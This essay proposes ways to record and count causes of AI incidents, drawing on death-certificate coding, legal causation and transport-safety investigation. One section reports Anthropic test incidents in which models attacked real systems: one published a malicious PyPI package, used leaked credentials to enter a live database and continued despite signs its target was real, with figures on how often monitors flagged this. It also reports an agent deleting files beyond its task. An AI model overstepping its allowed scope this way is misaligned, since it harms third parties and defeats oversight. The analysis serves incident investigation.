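The three codes form a cluster, so a reader can see which source caused which harm. Most AI incident databases don't link their labels this way. A mode for harm despite correct use would suit AI systems that work as intended and still hurt people, such as Starbucks's scheduling program. "Unspecified" is useful too, because it shows that somebody looked for the mode and did not find it.

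WHO accepts "due to" and "caused by" as grounds for a causal code. It also accepts "possibly secondary to", because the clinician has made a judgement. "After" and "following" give only the order of events, so pneumonia after surgery does not count as a result of the surgery. For "associated with", the coder has to ask the clinician or look for other evidence. This would be a good rule for anyone who classifies AI incidents from the news, since a headline that someone died "after" using a chatbot is not a claim that the chatbot contributed.

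Events that did no harm have separate codes, for example when a nurse gives the wrong drug and the patient is fine. An AI register could likewise record near misses without counting them as harms.

The broken hip case shows the weakness of the three-part record. In WHO's example, the patient fell because a nurse forgot to put up the bedrails, but none of the codes include the nurse or the rails. The clinic's entry also leaves out the pharmacist. The record works well for counting the ways a product does harm, but the chain is needed to record deployment choices.

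### Vague labels and the questions that replace them

Neither kind of record is much use if the certifier fills it with ill-defined causes. Four are especially common in accounts of AI incidents:

| Label | Question to ask instead | A more useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| "Malfunction" | What did the system do, and what should it have done? | Assistant gave a dose in millilitres instead of milligrams |
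| "Hallucination" | What did the model make up, what information did it have, and who relied on it? | Model invented a court case without access to a legal database, and a lawyer cited it unchecked |
| "Human error" | Who did what, and what made the mistake likely? | Nurse used the assistant for a child; the screen did not mention the adults-only limit |
| "Rogue AI" | Which instruction or limit did the model go against, and what allowed it to act? | Agent deleted files outside its task, using a password left in a shared folder |

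Certifiers should always be allowed to answer "unknown". Requiring them to choose from a list of AI causes would encourage false answers, as New York's automatic checks did.

"Rogue" is the least informative of the four because it suggests a motive as well as an action. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue" and hacked three organisations in 2026. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which the model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it eventually broke into somebody else's computer. To prevent a repeat, a developer would need to know that the command had failed.

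### Anthropic's test incidents

All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected by mistake.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in which the fictional company told its staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious program and published it under that name on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked login details that the model used to enter that company's live database.

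| Line | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unauthorised access to a security company's database | Known |
| a | Model used login details leaked by the company's scanner | Known |
| b (a due to) | Scanner ran a malicious program that the model had published | Known |
| c1 (b due to) | Test machines had a working internet connection | Known |
| c2 (and to) | Model carried on despite strong signs that it was on the real internet | Known |
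| c3 (and to) | No monitor stopped the run | Probable |
| d1 (c1 due to) | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | Known |
| d2 (c2 due to) | Prompt denied internet access and set no limits on where to look | Possible |
| d3 (and to) | Anthropic left some alignment training out of this version of the model | Probable |
| Contributing factor | Anthropic found the run only in a later review, which delayed its warning to the company | Known |

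The connection is an easy link to test, because the model could not have reached PyPI without it. Anthropic tested the other links with reruns that serve as practical but-for tests. It restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing what the models had seen, and counted how often they went ahead.

Researchers tested whether the model's own tendencies mattered (c2) by putting other models in its place at the moment it committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next step in about 23% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. All the models faced the same situation, so the open connection cannot be the whole explanation. But the comparison covers only one step, and the other models might have gone wrong later.

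Whether a monitor would have stopped the run (c3) depends on the monitor. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

The prompt (d2) is the most interesting link, because it was central to Anthropic's first explanation. In July, the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the prompt.

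If a false belief was the cause, correcting it should have stopped the attack. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead with the attack about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model said.

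The missing limits are harder to judge. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A limit in the original prompt would have been much further back by then. It might still have kept the model from taking the first step, but these reruns did not test that.

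The evidence about training (d3) is better. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught it, for example, to accept failure when a task was impossible, and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, adding more of these exercises lowered the model's average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic calls the omission a mistake but has not found a single root cause, and with several causes acting together there may not be one.

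The other incidents need their own chains. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional company's. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. The false belief that mattered was therefore about permission. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it stopped in only about 5% of reruns from that point, so its good behaviour was partly luck.

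Anthropic's account of the causes changed as it examined them. In August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational security failure and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and recklessness). In September, Anthropic called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and said the error had exposed misaligned behaviour. "Proximate" is confusing here because the model took well over a thousand actions between reaching the internet and doing the harm. The error is better described as one of several causes that had to act together.

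All these tests come from the company whose model did the harm. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Feedback and management pressure

Some safety engineers would object to writing a chain at all. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, argues that accidents in complex systems come from a gradual loss of control over safety, often under pressure to save money or time. A chain of events starts at an arbitrary point, runs in one direction, and draws attention to whatever happened last.

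The clinic example shows how much a chain of causes can miss. The assistant works well for months, so the managers decide the pharmacist's check is a waste of time and drop it. Nobody then catches small errors, so fewer are reported. The managers take this as proof that the assistant is safe and extend it to more wards, where nurses trust it because everyone else does. Each decision looks reasonable to the person who makes it. The danger comes from the feedback loop, which a column of "due to" lines can't show because the lines run in only one direction.

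Anthropic's incidents have a similar background. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training exercises faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty ones. It suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents. An investigator who stopped at the configuration error would not have looked into these problems.

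The objection is right about how people often use chains, but investigators can answer much of it. A certifier can use dates to split a loop into separate entries: the check ended in March, reported errors fell in April, and the managers extended the assistant in May because of the fall. Tracing each branch back to a decision, as the rule requires, brings managers into the record. The investigator can also ask why each decision seemed sensible at the time, a question that Leveson's own method relies on. "To save staff time" is a better answer than "negligence" because it identifies a pressure that will remain after the clinic has replaced the manager.

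The objection is still partly right, because a few lines can't capture a company's priorities. An investigator who wants to redesign a whole system should draw its controls and feedback in full, as Leveson recommends. But such a study can take months, and studies of different accidents are hard to combine. Death certificates also leave out broader causes. One that lists "lung cancer" doesn't explain why the patient smoked or how tobacco companies advertised, but counts of lung cancer deaths helped persuade researchers that those questions were worth asking.

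## Recording incidents in which a person took the last step

The but-for test treats a person's act like any other cause. If a patient was harmed because an AI assistant recommended the wrong dose and a nurse trusted it, the record lists both as causes. People are less willing to accept this when someone intended the harm. A burglar may have needed a crowbar, but nobody lists the shop that sold it as a cause of the burglary. Whoever records AI incidents has to decide whether to treat a chatbot, a driving system or a targeting program like the shop.

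### When a human act breaks the chain

Hart and Honoré, whose work led to the NESS test, gave the best-known defence of this intuition in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken. If a light breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. The cigarette was necessary both times, so the but-for test can't explain the difference. Hart and Honoré argue that we do not normally trace a harm back through a voluntary act intended to produce it.

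They used "voluntary" strictly, to mean that the person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the relevant facts. Someone who acts under a threat, by mistake or in a seriously disturbed state of mind does not break the causal chain.

The usual reply is that a deliberate act does not break the chain of causation if somebody had a duty to guard against it. In an English case from 1948, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because the risk of thieves was the reason for locking the door. A similar principle in American law covers crimes as well as careless acts.

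In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this reasoning to a man who died by suicide in a police cell. The police knew he was at risk and had a duty to protect him, so they could not rely on his own act as a defence. The judges still halved the damages because of his part in the death.

Hart and Honoré accepted many such cases as exceptions, so the two views are closer than they appear. But foreseeability is a weak test for a very popular product. Lawyers suing OpenAI cite the company's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025 (petition in the file of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Superior Court of California, 2026). A company with that many users can foresee almost any kind of harmful act by some of them. It would be absurd to count ChatGPT as a cause of every such act, so someone also has to ask whether the product made a difference.

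A court must eventually decide whether the earlier party is liable. A register of incidents can record both the deliberate act and what came before it, if each has its own field.

### WHO's rules on suicide and on medical devices

The mortality rule on suicide looks like Hart and Honoré's view without the exceptions. WHO tells coders not to accept suicide as due to any other cause. If a doctor writes that an injury was due to self-harm, and the self-harm was due to depression, the coder rejects the link to depression and selects self-harm as the underlying cause. The depression then appears only in a multiple-cause tabulation.

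However, the coder never asks whether the person acted freely. WHO treats most accidents similarly, with exceptions such as a fall caused by weak bones. If a doctor writes that a stroke led to a fatal car crash, the coder records the crash as the underlying cause. These rules group suicides together and crashes together in the statistics, which helps people who work on preventing them. They do not mean that the depression or the stroke played no part.

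WHO's rule on medical devices, under which the death of the patient on a heart pump was traced to a hurricane, also applies when a person's movement or mistake interferes with a device. In one example, a patient attached to a respirator fell out of bed, bled from the windpipe and died of pneumonia, and the underlying cause is the fall. In another, the line that supplied a patient's heart drugs was accidentally pulled out. The certificate does not describe the accident, so the coder has to use a code for an unspecified unintentional cause.

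WHO's reason in both examples is that the certificate does not mention a malfunction. Coders therefore assume that a device worked unless the doctor wrote otherwise. That is reasonable for a respirator, because hospital staff would probably notice if it failed, but it would be a poor assumption for a chatbot, because outsiders often cannot tell whether the model behaved as its developer intended. A chatbot could also do harm without malfunctioning, for example by agreeing too readily with a despairing user.

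### What a death certificate could record about a chatbot

Suppose someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. The death certificate would record the injury, the manner of death and any illness the certifier considered relevant. The certifier could mention the chatbot as a contributing factor, but a coder would still select self-harm as the underlying cause. ICD-11 has optional codes for objects involved in an injury, such as a bed or scaffolding. Such a code could show at most that a chatbot was involved, not what it had written or whether the person would otherwise have lived.

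An inquest can identify what contributed to a death by self-harm. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017. In 2022 a coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. He could conclude this because the inquest had examined posts she had seen on Instagram and Pinterest. The finding is public, but a statistician with only the code for the underlying cause would not know about it.

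Death statistics therefore cannot show how many suicides involved a chatbot, or whether the number is rising. Investigators need the conversations. In the first cases to reach the courts, the two sides have argued over which parts of those conversations the public should see.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI. They said ChatGPT had isolated him from the people he loved and become his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn users and wrongful death.

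OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT had caused the death. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it argued that if there was a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

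The list of wrongful uses combines several claims. One is that Adam broke the terms of service, which depends on what the terms said. Another is that his use was unforeseeable, which depends on what OpenAI knew about its users, and a company may fully expect teenagers to break its rules. Neither claim establishes whether the chatbot's replies made his death more likely.

The 100 messages also support both sides. They show that a safeguard was working, at least in part, but ChatGPT presumably sent them because the conversations contained signs of danger, which makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could mean that he would have died anyway, or that he was especially vulnerable to a product that made things worse. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents quoted selected portions of the chats that need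 more context. That is a fair reason to wait for the full transcripts before recording a cause.

A later suit would test the argument about earlier illness. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. The organization says he had no history of mental health problems and the police found no family or emotional cause. According to the complaint, ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If those facts are right, OpenAI can't attribute his death to an earlier illness, though it could still dispute what effect the conversations had.

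In negligence cases, California's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. The state's supreme court chose this test in 1991, partly because jurors who heard "proximate cause" tended to look for the nearest cause. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so a jury could accept that Adam was already ill and still find against OpenAI.

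No court has yet decided that question. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 California suits, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general had also filed suits in October. In a separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, a judge refused in April to wait for the state courts. The ruling was about how the cases overlapped, not what caused the deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

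A register should mark the link between ChatGPT and Adam's death as pending until a court or an independent investigator has examined the evidence. The parents blame a model flaw and the defendant blames misuse, so entering either as the cause would adopt one side's case.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The job of the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was to watch the road and take over if something went wrong.

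The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

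The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

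Prosecutors went further towards blaming the operator. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

Investigators disagree about whether to name a probable cause, but even under Hart and Honoré's view the causal chain would not stop at Vasquez, because she did not mean to hurt anyone and automation complacency made her inattention predictable. The Board's word "contributing" also understates Uber's part, because the company's decision to rely on one poorly supervised operator was part of the main causal chain. A table that counted only the probable cause would show a distracted operator and omit the company's part.

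### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee's crash in Key Largo also involved a distracted driver and a system that did not stop. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla said no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

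The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed 33% of that, plus the punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal.

The percentages help divide the damages, but they measure fault, not how much of the crash each party caused. The crash probably would not have happened if McGee had watched the road. If the plaintiffs were right about Autopilot, it also would not have happened if Tesla had kept drivers from using the system there. If a register multiplied ten identical crashes by Tesla's 33%, a reader might conclude that a safer design would prevent about three of them, when it might prevent all ten.

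If a register instead counted the crash under whoever had the largest share in causing it, the crash would go under the driver. So would the Tempe crash, based on the Board's finding of probable cause. Both crashes involved automation complacency, but the register would list them as two cases of human error.

### The strike on a school in Minab

During the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven, a military targeting system that uses AI, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

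Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and added that a human makes the final decision.

That statement identifies who took the last step, but it does not show that the causal chain ends there. If old intelligence led the officers to think the school was a military site, they acted deliberately but without knowing the most important fact. Hart and Honoré held that a person's act breaks the chain only if it is informed, so even on their view the officers' decision would not break the link to whoever supplied the wrong information, or to whatever system presented it as current.

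"Over-reliance on AI" is an ill-defined cause. To name a more specific one, an investigator would need to know whether Maven proposed the target, how old the data was and whether the screen showed this, who received the warnings, and how long the reviewers had. A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, doesn't by itself show that anyone rushed, because many teams can work at once and planners may have checked some targets months earlier.

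The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The deaths are known, but until it does, every cause given in the press reports is at best possible. The Pentagon also has an interest in the answer, so its findings will need an independent review.

### Recording intent separately

ICD codes for the cause of an injury include intent. If a head injury led to dementia and the certificate gives no details of how the injury happened, the coder chooses between codes for an accident, self-harm, an assault and an event of undetermined intent. Including intent works well enough for deaths, because preventing assaults takes different measures from preventing falls.

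For AI incidents, it would hide what similar events have in common. Besides Raine, OpenAI faces a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known his plans. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy say she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

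The three suits allege that the same product gave dangerous replies to three people. One meant to harm himself, another meant to harm others, and the third apparently meant no harm. If a register filed the first two under "misuse" and the third under "model flaw", nobody could use its tables to check whether the replies had a common fault.

A better rule is to record the person's intent in one field and the system's effect in others. The existing "misuse" and "intent" fields mostly combine the two. In the intent field, the certifier should record whether the person meant to cause harm, to whom, and how strong the evidence is. Hoffmann points out that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between accident and deliberate harm, so the field needs more options than yes and no. It also needs an "undetermined" option. Whether the person broke the terms of service is a separate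 fact, and so is whether the company foresaw it.

The certifier then asks three questions about the system, including the way its deployer set it up:

- Did it make the person's act *easier*, by providing a skill, information or speed that they would otherwise have lacked?
- Did it make the act *likelier*, by encouraging it, misleading the person or lulling them into inattention?
- Did it make the act *harder to catch*, by hiding the danger or removing a safeguard?

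Each answer needs a comparison, such as the same driver in a car that checked whether he was looking at the road. Each also needs a label of known, probable or possible, or an entry of "pending". The four cases might look like this:

| | Raine | Tempe | Key Largo | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last human act | Suicide | Operator looked away | Driver looked for his phone | Officers ordered the strike |
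| Intent | Harm to self | No harm; careless | No harm; careless | Harm to a military target (possible) |
| Easier? | Pending | No | No | Probable: it sped up targeting |
| Likelier? | Pending; his parents say yes | Probable: automation complacency | Probable: he trusted Autopilot | Pending |
| Harder to catch? | Pending; his parents say it isolated him | Known: one operator, and Volvo's braking disabled | Possible | Pending |

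The table shows that a distracted person took the last step in both car crashes, and that the system probably made the distraction more likely. Neither "human error" nor "AI failure" would convey both facts. The table doesn't determine who should pay damages or go to prison.

For a death such as Adam Raine's, "likelier" will often be the hardest question to answer. Researchers can rerun a model to see how often it gives a dangerous reply, but they cannot observe what would have happened to the person without the model. The answer may remain "possible" even after a trial. A jury in a civil case needs only to find a claim more likely than not, so a verdict for the family would justify "probable" more readily than "known".

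### Testing the rule on fraud

Fraud is the clearest case of a deliberate act, because a swindler usually acts freely and knows what they are doing. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them AI-generated fakes, and made 15 transfers worth about $25 million.

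The rule needs a correction here because the employee, who took the last step, meant no harm. A register that recorded only the last person's intent would class one of the best-known AI frauds as unintentional. It should record the intent of everyone whose act is part of the causal chain. This entry would then show that the swindlers meant to steal and that they deceived the employee.

With that change, the three questions work well. AI probably made the fraud easier, since impersonating a group of people convincingly would once have required actors and make-up. It made the fraud harder to catch, because the call overcame the employee's suspicion. We don't know whether it made the swindlers more likely to attempt a fraud at all, since they might otherwise have tried another scheme. If they had used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in an email that would have fooled the employee anyway,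 the answer to all three questions would be no, and the register could leave the chatbot out of the chain.

The questions also help to separate remedies. Suppose that a gang using ordinary voices makes 1,000 calls and deceives 2% of the people it rings, which is 20 victims. With AI, it can make 5,000 calls using cloned voices that deceive 5%, which is 250 victims. Limiting the gang to 1,000 calls would prevent 200 of these frauds and leave 50. Stopping the voice cloning but not the extra calls would prevent 150 and leave 100. Doing both would prevent 230, which is less than the sum of 350 because the two effects overlap, as the clinic's causes did.

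Calculating these percentages for real frauds requires counting the calls that failed. Incident databases rarely include those calls, because most people who hang up on a swindler have no loss to report.

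## Choosing which cause to count

The record of one AI incident may list six or seven causes, but a regulator's annual summary often has room for only one, so someone needs a rule for choosing it. The rule matters as much as the investigation, because two registers with identical records can report different leading causes if they use different rules.

### Five rules for the same 100 harms

People who code death certificates generally look for the earliest event in the chain that led to the death, because preventing that event would prevent everything that followed. This rule also makes investigators look beyond the person who last touched the system. But the cause it selects depends on how far back someone managed to trace the chain, which varies a lot between AI incidents.

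The last link is the easiest to establish. A journalist can usually find out what a driver or nurse did even if the company keeps its logs secret, so coders will rarely disagree about it. But it is often the hardest link to change, because tired and busy people will keep making mistakes.

A safety manager might prefer to count the cause that is easiest to prevent, such as the missing confirmation step at Railway, because readers can act on it. But which cause is easiest to prevent depends on what each remedy costs and who would pay for it, and developers and deployers are unlikely to agree about that.

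Another option is to count the link in the causal chain that is most likely to recur. A report on aircraft certification from the US National Academies argues for acting on individual links according to how often they recur and whether they could contribute to future accidents. This is a good way to set priorities, but it requires a forecast, so the figures for 2026 would be out of date as soon as the developer corrected the model.

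Finally, a register can decline to choose and count every cause.

The clinic's 100 harms show how much the rule matters. Sixty of them needed both the model's confusion of units (M) and the missing pharmacist's check (D). Another 25 needed M and a user who broke the instructions (U), and the remaining 15 needed D and U. The model had the flaw before the clinic bought it, the managers ended the check later, and the user acted on the day of the harm. M is therefore the earliest cause whenever it is present, and U is the latest.

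Two of the rules need further assumptions. Suppose restoring the check is the easiest remedy, followed by correcting the model and then changing how people use it. Suppose also that the clinic has since restored the check, so the model flaw is the most likely cause to recur, followed by users' breaches.

| Rule | M | D | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest link | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| Last link | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
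| Easiest to prevent | 25 | 75 | 0 | 100 |
| Most likely to recur | 85 | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| Every cause counted | 85 | 75 | 40 | 200 |
| Each harm divided equally | 42.5 | 37.5 | 20 | 100 |

While agreeing on the facts about every patient, the developer could truthfully say that its model was the last link in the causal chain for none of the harms, and the clinic could truthfully say that the model was the earliest link for 85 of them.

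Rules that choose a cause by its place in the sequence are a particular problem for AI incidents because the steps usually happen in the same order. Diseases can occur in different orders, so heart failure may lead to kidney failure in one patient and result from it in another. With AI, a developer usually trains the model before a deployer installs it and a user types something in. A rule that selects the earliest link will therefore tend to select the developer, and one that selects the last link will tend to select the user, almost regardless of what happened.

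### Sharing a death among its causes

Counting only one cause per death leaves out nearly 70% of the conditions doctors record on death certificates in the United States and nearly 74% in Czechia, according to *Are contributory causes of death in part 2 of the death certificate*.

Some diseases are much more likely than others to be counted as the underlying cause when they appear on a death certificate. *Underlying and contributing causes of mortality from CDC WONDER* examined American deaths from 2011 to 2019 among people aged 25 or over. Cancer was the underlying cause in 91% of the deaths in which it was either an underlying or a contributing cause, but for heart disease the share was only 53%. Deaths involving the same two diseases were also often counted under different causes. Of the 233,940 certificates that listed both diabetes and a heart attack, 54% were counted as heart attack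 deaths and 35% as diabetes deaths.

The simplest remedy is multiple-cause tabulation, which counts every cause listed on a death certificate. *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* (Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2022) applies this to deaths from 2015 to 2017. High blood pressure was not among the 20 leading underlying causes, but it came fourth when every mention counted.

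Statisticians can give each death a total weight of 1 and divide it among the causes, so that the totals don't exceed the number of deaths. *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death* (Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2016) compares the usual method with three ways of dividing this weight. In the paper's example, a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) developed respiratory failure and then pneumonia, and also had diabetes and dementia.

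| Condition | Underlying cause only | Equal shares | Half to underlying cause, rest to all others | Half to underlying cause, rest to Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (line 1a) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Respiratory failure (line 1b) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| COPD (line 1c) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes (Part 2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Dementia (Part 2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

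Piffaretti and colleagues prefer the last column. Diabetes and dementia were separate problems, but pneumonia and respiratory failure resulted from the lung disease, so giving them a share would take weight away from the disease that started the chain.

The choice of weights can even change the direction of the result. For France in 2010, the death rate from diabetes was 25% lower with equal shares than with the usual method, but 30% higher with the last column's weights. Piffaretti and colleagues accept that their weights are subjective but point out that giving the underlying cause a weight of 1 is subjective too.

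Dobson, McElwee and colleagues (2023), in *A new data driven method for summarising multiple cause of death data*, tried to let the certificates determine the weights. If the underlying cause is *u*, a contributing cause *c* receives:

weight of *c* = (share of all deaths from *u* that also list *c*) ÷ (number of contributing causes on this certificate)

The underlying cause gets the remaining share of the death. Suppose disease A is the underlying cause of five deaths, and two of the five certificates also list disease B. On a certificate that lists only A and B, B gets 2/5 of the death and A gets the other 3/5.

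Among Australians aged 60 or over, high blood pressure accounted for 1.13% of deaths when only the underlying cause was counted, 2.05% with these weights, and 4.61% when the underlying cause received half the weight. The method avoids choosing an arbitrary number, but it assumes that conditions often listed together are causally connected, when doctors may list a common condition out of habit. In one of Dobson and colleagues' invented examples, the underlying cause gets no weight because both contributing causes appear on every certificate with that underlying cause.

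Weighting would not settle the argument between the developer and the clinic either. Each of the clinic's harms had two causes, so giving half of each harm to the earliest cause has the same result as dividing it equally. If the earliest cause receives three-quarters, the model's share rises from 42.5 to 63.75, the clinic's falls from 37.5 to 26.25, and the users' falls from 20 to 10.

Weighted figures are useful for comparing causes because they add up correctly, but they are not counts of events. Bishop and colleagues' weights reduced Australia's suicide figure from 9,132 to the equivalent of 5,850 because many of the certificates also listed other conditions. The drop of about 3,300 does not mean that fewer people died by suicide.

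Setting the weights also requires knowing how the causes were connected. *Post-pandemic mortality patterns and COVID-19 burden considering multiple death causes* used Austrian data that identify the underlying cause but do not distinguish complications from contributing factors, so it had to give complications a share as well. Anyone weighting the causes in an AI incident database would have the same problem if its editors had kept labels but not the links between them.

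### Probable cause or contributing factors

Accident investigators have faced a similar choice. The U.S. Code requires the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Tempe crash, to establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of an accident. Naming a probable cause commits the Board to an answer, which a busy legislator can find in one paragraph. The Board can include several items in the probable cause and list contributing factors after them.

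Deciding what belongs in that paragraph is difficult. On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in heavy snow, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 78 people. Galison's *An Accident of History* describes how investigators concluded that ice had blocked a pressure probe, which made the engines' thrust look higher than it was. The wings also had snow and ice on them. In a flight simulator, neither low thrust nor icy wings alone brought the plane down, but together they did.

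Many other things had gone wrong. One de-icing truck had the wrong nozzle, so its mixture contained 18% glycol (an antifreeze) instead of 30%, and the plane had waited in a long queue after de-icing. The Board named three failures by the crew as the probable cause: they had not used the engines' anti-ice system, they had taken off with ice on the wings, and the captain had not abandoned the take-off when the instruments looked wrong. It listed the long delay only as a contributing factor. Galison sees a tension in such reports between tracing an accident to one critical act and spreading its causes across people and organisations.

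Critics think the Board has too often resolved this tension by blaming the crew. Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)* describes such complaints about the Board's report on a 1997 airliner crash in Guam. The Board found that the probable cause was the captain's poorly briefed and executed approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. Others replied that the report was old and that investigators now use more sophisticated methods.

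Australian investigators used to name a single cause too. In 1983 a tribunal criticised them for listing only a pilot's action, and they began to report "significant factors" instead. But they interpreted the term so strictly that most reports still listed little beyond technical faults and the crew's actions. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) why it now reports contributing factors without ranking them.

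The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as something that increased risk and whose absence would probably have prevented the accident, made its consequences less serious, or prevented another contributing factor. This is broader than a contributing factor on a death certificate, because it includes the causes in the main chain.

The Bureau usually avoids the word "cause" because lawyers associate it with blame. It also does not rank contributing factors, partly because readers may take the ranking as a division of responsibility. Instead, it judges importance by the risk to future journeys. In 1999, for example, a Boeing 747 overran a wet runway in Bangkok. Heavy rain contributed, but nobody could have prevented it. Investigators did not think the runway's lack of drainage grooves had contributed, but they reported it as a safety issue because it could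 contribute to a future accident.

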